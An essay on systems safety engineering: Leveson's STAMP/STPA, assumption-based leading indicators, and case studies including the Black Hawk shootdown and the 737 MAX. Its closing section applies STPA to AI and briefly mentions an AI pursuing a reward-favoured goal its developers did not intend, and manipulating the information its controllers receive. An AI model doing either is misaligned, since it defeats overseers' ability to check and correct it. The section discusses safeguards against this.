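Scott Snook, who wrote a book about the accident, coined the term *practical drift* for what he saw as its cause. ISHN's *Practical drift and writing safety rules* quotes his definition, the "slow, steady uncoupling of local practice from written procedures".

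Leveson, Allen and Storey describe several such gaps in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*. Written orders required fighters to sweep the zone before any other allied aircraft entered. But the Black Hawk helicopters flew so often to a town just inside it that they had an official exception, and nobody had told the fighter pilots. The helicopters also stayed on the radio frequency meant for flights on the way to the zone. Their commander understood this to be a safety measure, since they lacked the fighters' anti-jamming radios. The fighter pilots had orders to turn off anti-jamming when they talked to certain other aircraft, but the list of those aircraft left out Black Hawks.

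The helicopters were also transmitting the identification code for flights over Turkey, so the lead fighter pilot's equipment did not recognise them as friendly. He flew past them and mistook them for a Russian-built type that Iraq used. His training photographs showed Black Hawks from the ground, without the extra fuel tanks that these carried. He asked the other pilot to confirm, and took the reply, "tally two", as a yes, although the other pilot meant only that he could see two helicopters.

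Drift explains only part of this. The exception and the radio arrangement had made sense to the people who used them, but the misunderstanding between the two pilots arose in seconds. Bisbey (2014), in *Toward a Theory of Practical Drift in Teams*, defines practical drift as unintentional, so an official exception fits the definition poorly. The exception was also dangerous only because the fighter pilots still believed that no friendly helicopters could be in the zone.

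### Accidents as a loss of control

Leveson's accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), gives such mistaken beliefs a central role. In STAMP, safety depends on enforcing limits on what the system does, such as "never fire on friendly aircraft", and accidents happen when the controls, from the pilots up to the high command, fail to enforce them. Older methods explain an accident as a chain of failures, such as broken parts and human errors, each leading to the next.

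This can happen even when every part works. All the aircraft's equipment worked as intended, except perhaps the identification equipment, which gave one response that nobody has fully explained. But the fighter pilots were acting on a wrong process model. Leveson gives a similar explanation for the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander, whose software registered noise from the leg sensors as a landing and shut off the engines too soon.

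In *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk* (2004), Leveson credits Rasmussen with the most sophisticated earlier model but objects that it still describes each level of an organisation as a chain of events. Rasmussen's model also concentrates on what happens after a hazard has appeared, whereas Leveson wants designers to prevent the hazard.

Her method for doing this, *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), has four steps. Waymo's trouble with school buses can illustrate them.

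1. **Name the losses and hazards.** The loss is an injured child. The hazard is a car moving past a bus while children are boarding.
2. **Draw the control structure.** Software drives the car, remote assistants advise the software, and engineers change it. The analyst also marks what information each of them gets back.
3. **Look for unsafe control actions.** A controller can fail to act when it should, act when it shouldn't, act at the wrong time, or stop too soon or continue for too long. A car that waits for a bus and then leaves while the lights are still flashing has stopped waiting too soon.
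4. **Work out how each one could happen.** The software might wrongly predict that it is blocking the bus, or an assistant might wrongly answer that the signals are off.

The fourth step might have exposed the conflict between Waymo's rules before the August release, though that is easier to see now that the cause is known.

### Turning an assumption into a warning

In *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, Leveson (2015) uses this analysis to decide what to monitor. A *leading indicator* is a sign that appears before an accident. Many companies use general ones, such as leaks or overdue maintenance, but Leveson thinks decades of work on these have achieved little. Before the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, NASA was collecting 600 measurements a month on the programme, and none helped to predict the loss. Telling staff to watch for "weak signals"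 doesn't help either, because there are always odd signs that lead to nothing. She therefore ties her indicators to specific assumptions.

The first task is to record the assumptions. Leveson did this for TCAS, a system that warns pilots of nearby aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. Its designers required it to work with up to 0.3 aircraft per square nautical mile, which within a radius of 5 nautical miles comes to

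π × 5² × 0.3 ≈ 24 aircraft.

They assumed that traffic might reach this density by 1990 and would not exceed it for the next 20 years. An assumption written this way includes a date by which somebody should review it.

Leveson would include any assumption that could plausibly fail during the system's life, without estimating how likely that is. She distrusts such estimates for new technology. Engineers expected the Boeing 787's lithium-ion batteries to have one failure per 10 million flight hours. At that rate, there should have been about 0.005 failures in the first 52,000 hours, but there were two.

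Next, designers try to keep each assumption true through what Leveson calls *shaping actions*. For example, TCAS can't detect an aircraft without a working transponder, the radio device that reports its position, so aviation authorities can require every aircraft to carry one. Designers also use *hedging actions* to prepare for the assumption to fail. An airline can train its pilots to keep looking out of the window for aircraft without transponders.

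Designers set *signposts*, events that trigger a planned review, for the changes they can foresee. The arrival of drones in the same airspace would be a signpost for TCAS, because its designers assumed that other aircraft would not make sudden manoeuvres. Designers cannot foresee every change, so somebody also has to check regularly whether the assumptions hold.

Leveson's *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) describes a 2014 reactor explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Designers and operators believed that the reactor's catalyst could not react with ethylbenzene, the liquid used to warm it up. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition changed over the years and nobody repeated them. During a restart, the two reacted and caused the explosion. A signpost, in this case an inexpensive rule to repeat the tests whenever the composition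 changed, could have prevented the accident.

The last task is to name who must respond. Each indicator should include the assumption, how and when to check it, and what to do if it has failed. Leveson wants people to agree on the response beforehand, because they tend to explain away bad news once responding would put them at a disadvantage. She also suggests giving the job to people outside the project. Two years before the 1984 toxic gas leak at the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, an audit had found many of the plant's safety devices inoperable or inadequate, but the company did not make sure that anyone repaired them. The Black Hawk pilots had also complained, six months before the shootdown, that fighters kept locking their radar onto them, but they got new radios only after the accident.

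### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already flying at a steep angle to the oncoming air. Boeing therefore added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. A high reading from one of the aircraft's two angle sensors was enough to trigger it. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed again five seconds later.

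NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains how Boeing assessed the danger of MCAS acting when it shouldn't. Boeing rated it as "major", two levels below "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would recognise the stabiliser's movement and counter it immediately. It also assumed that, if the movement continued, they would follow the procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes turning off the electric motor with two *cutout switches*. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, allowed manufacturers to make these assumptions.

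Boeing's simulator tests with pilots reproduced the stabiliser's movement but not the fault behind it. In flight, a faulty angle sensor also triggers warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree, and sets off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. The airline pilots therefore had to recognise the stabiliser problem among several alarms that the simulator pilots did not face.

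| Flight | Sensor error | What the crew did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the flight before the crash | About 20° | Countered several pushes, then used the cutout switches | Landed |
| Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | About 20° | Countered more than 20 pushes in six minutes, but not the last few fully | Crashed, 189 dead |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 | About 59° | Countered the first push only partly, then apparently used the cutout switches | Crashed, 157 dead |

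All three crews reacted differently, and none as Boeing had assumed. Even the crew that landed safely first had to counter several pushes.

If Boeing had used Leveson's method, its record for this assumption might have looked like this:

| | Entry for the 737 MAX |
|---|---|
| Assumption | Pilots recognise and counter an unwanted push immediately |
| Keep it true | Train pilots on MCAS and tell them clearly when the angle sensors disagree |
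| Prepare for failure | Limit how often and how far MCAS can push |
| Check before service | Give airline pilots a faulty sensor in a simulator, with every alarm it causes, and time them |
| Check in service | Search flight data for repeated pushes that pilots had to counter |
| Response | Switch off MCAS or stop flights until someone has found the cause |
| Who responds | A safety office outside the aircraft programme |

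A check needs a limit, so somebody would have had to define "immediately" in seconds. The simulator test would have been the most valuable entry, since it could have exposed the problem before the aircraft carried any passengers. The check in service would have been much less likely to expose it in time. NTSB describes only one flight with this fault before the first crash, and somebody would have had to analyse its data before the aircraft took off again.

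### The directive and the redesign

On 7 November 2018, nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive that changed the flight manual. It described what a faulty angle sensor could do and told pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off for the rest of the flight.

This was an output fix, since MCAS stayed the same and pilots had to override it. It was fast and needed no new parts. But it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem in time, which the crash had just called into question. The manual made this more likely by describing the symptoms, but it could not reduce the number of alarms.

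The Ethiopian crew talked about the cutout switches and then apparently used them. By then the stabiliser was so far out of position that they had to keep pulling on the column to fly level. About half a minute before the crash, the switches appear to have been on again, based on the flight data. The pilots briefly used the electric motor to raise the nose, and five seconds later MCAS pushed it down again.

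Aviation authorities then grounded the aircraft until Boeing had redesigned MCAS. In the version that the FAA approved in November 2020, MCAS compares both sensors and does nothing if they clearly disagree. It pushes the nose down only once each time the angle gets too high, and never so far that the pilots can't counter it by pulling on the column. MCAS has the same goal as before, so this is an assumption change. The design no longer relies on a single sensor being right, and it relies much less on how fast the pilots react.

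The redesign took two years, compared with nine days for the directive, and it corrected only one type of aircraft. The NTSB was concerned that manufacturers might have used similar assumptions to assess other aircraft. It recommended that the FAA require manufacturers to consider every alarm that could accompany a fault, and that the agency develop better ways to test assumptions about pilots.

### Unknown assumptions and long lists

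An organisation can't monitor an assumption it doesn't know it is making. Boeing had listed its assumption about pilots, but not the further assumption that other alarms would make no difference. Leveson replies that a systematic analysis finds more assumptions, and that after any surprise the organisation should ask why the assumption was not on its list. Even with these improvements, the list will remain incomplete.

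Still, somebody knew about many of the assumptions that fail. Shell had tested its catalyst, and the Patriot's designers expected short running times, although the Army's warning to its crews never stated a limit. In these cases, an ordinary list of assumptions with dates and names might have been enough.

Such lists can get long. Leveson admits she cannot prove the work is manageable, but reports that documenting TCAS did not take unreasonable effort. For a new safety authority within the shuttle programme, she and her colleagues found 250 risks, most of which did not need continual checking. At a drinking water plant, a related method produced 43 warning signs, 37 of them new, and the plant adopted 14.

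False alarms are another problem, as they were with the hospital alerts. An organisation that runs 250 checks a month, each with a 1 percent chance of a false alarm, would get two or three false alarms a month, and each may require a planned response, such as stopping a production line. Leveson's rule of including everything that could plausibly fail makes this worse by adding checks. She would rank indicators by how severe the harm could be, which helps an organisation decide what to check most often.

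### Thin evidence

No trial has shown that monitoring assumptions prevents accidents, and such a trial would be very hard to run. Suppose that a typical plant has a major accident once in 50 years and that monitoring halves the rate. If 100 plants used it for five years and 100 others did not, we would expect 5 accidents in the first group and 10 in the second. The difference between the groups would typically vary by about 4 through chance alone, so even a trial this large could easily miss the effect.

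Researchers can more easily test whether the hazard analysis, STPA, finds faults. Leveson acknowledges in a 2026 paper that very few scientific studies have compared it with HAZOP, the process industry's usual method, and calls one at a fertiliser plant the best so far. A HAZOP team had studied the plant before it opened and recommended 436 actions, but missed a flaw that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. A second team, which didn't know about the fire, applied STPA and found the flaw with less than half as many people and in less than half the time.

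That is encouraging, but the comparison favoured STPA because the researchers used a plant where HAZOP was already known to have missed something. A fair test would also include plants where HAZOP had caught the important faults, to see whether STPA misses any of them.

### When departures from the design are useful

Erik Hollnagel and Sidney Dekker, safety researchers associated with *resilience engineering*, object to treating departures from the design as a warning sign. They argue that designers can't foresee every situation and that a system often keeps working because people adapt. People make the same adjustments when everything goes well, so an adjustment that preceded an accident did not necessarily cause it.

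Rasmussen's work supports this view. He noted that people practically never follow rules to the letter, and that civil servants can strike by following them exactly. Even in nuclear power stations, operators' departures from formal rules often seemed quite rational given their workload.

This is a good argument against punishing every departure, but a weaker one against monitoring assumptions. An indicator can show that the practice is fine and the rule is out of date. The helicopters' exception was a useful adaptation, and the fighter pilots only needed to know about it. An adaptation can also work for a long time and then fail when something else changes. A Swiss air traffic control centre had got into the habit of leaving one controller on duty at night instead of two. On the night in 2002 when two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, maintenance had also disabled that controller's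 audible collision alarm. Someone who knew about both changes could have postponed the maintenance or called in a second controller.

The objection does matter for what happens after a check. If staff expect a reprimand whenever practice differs from the manual, they will hide the difference, and the organisation will lose the information it needs.

### Stopping the harm first

When a large online service fails, engineers usually try to restore it first, for instance by going back to the previous version, and look for the cause later. An output fix suits this approach because it is fast, often needs no diagnosis and is easy to undo. A change to the goal or a basic assumption takes longer and can introduce new faults.

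The argument for correcting causes as well as outputs is that an output fix has to keep working for as long as the cause remains. It often depends on people who get tired or change jobs, and it does nothing for other systems with the same flaw. Argyris's double-loop learning rests on a similar argument. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) cites Leveson's view that it is a mistake to respond to an accident by addressing only the event that triggered it. The organisation should also correct whatever allowed its controls to weaken.

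These arguments conflict only if an organisation has to choose one kind of fix. Suppose that a fault causes one incident a week. An output fix, available at once, prevents 80 percent of them. A redesign takes 12 weeks and has a 90 percent chance of removing the cause. The expected number of incidents is then:

| | First year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| Output fix only | 10.4 | 31.2 |
| Redesign only | 16.0 | 26.4 |
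| Both | 3.2 | 5.3 |

The output fix works better at first and the redesign works better in the long run, but doing both is far better than doing either alone. The main danger is that nobody will pay for the redesign once the output fix has made incidents rare.

The 737 MAX adds the condition that a temporary fix should not rely on an assumption the accident has cast doubt on. Grounding the aircraft in November 2018 would have been an equally reversible output fix, and it would not have depended on how pilots reacted. But it would have been very expensive, and the case for it was less clear after one crash than after two.

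### Applying the method to AI

Barrett and colleagues adapted STPA to systems that contain AI. For each part of a control loop, they listed ways an AI could cause it to fail, as prompts for analysts of particular systems. Many concern the human controller's process model. For example, a company may believe that it has trained a model to pursue one goal when the reward favoured a slightly different one, and its tests may not distinguish the two. Other prompts concern the organisation, which may depend on the AI too much to switch it off, or may relax its rules because nothing has gone wrong yet.

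They found the list straightforward to apply to an imaginary intelligence agency that uses AI agents to search chat messages for bomb threats. But they had written the list themselves, and the agency did not exist, so this shows little about how useful the list would be to anyone else.

Barrett and colleagues considered only how people control a system that contains AI while the system is in use. They left out groups of interacting agents, AI that changes its own training, and people who deliberately undermine the controls. They do not try to solve the problem of giving an AI the right goals, and they consider it an open question whether their framework could be applied to AI far more capable than today's. They did not compare the framework with other methods, and they note that no hazard analysis is guaranteed to find every hazard.

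Some assumptions about AI are easy to check, such as whether a test environment is cut off from the internet. Others are harder because, as Barrett and colleagues point out, an AI may manipulate the information its controllers receive. Leveson's indicators work only if the checks are accurate, so controllers have to keep the evidence behind those checks where the AI can't alter it.
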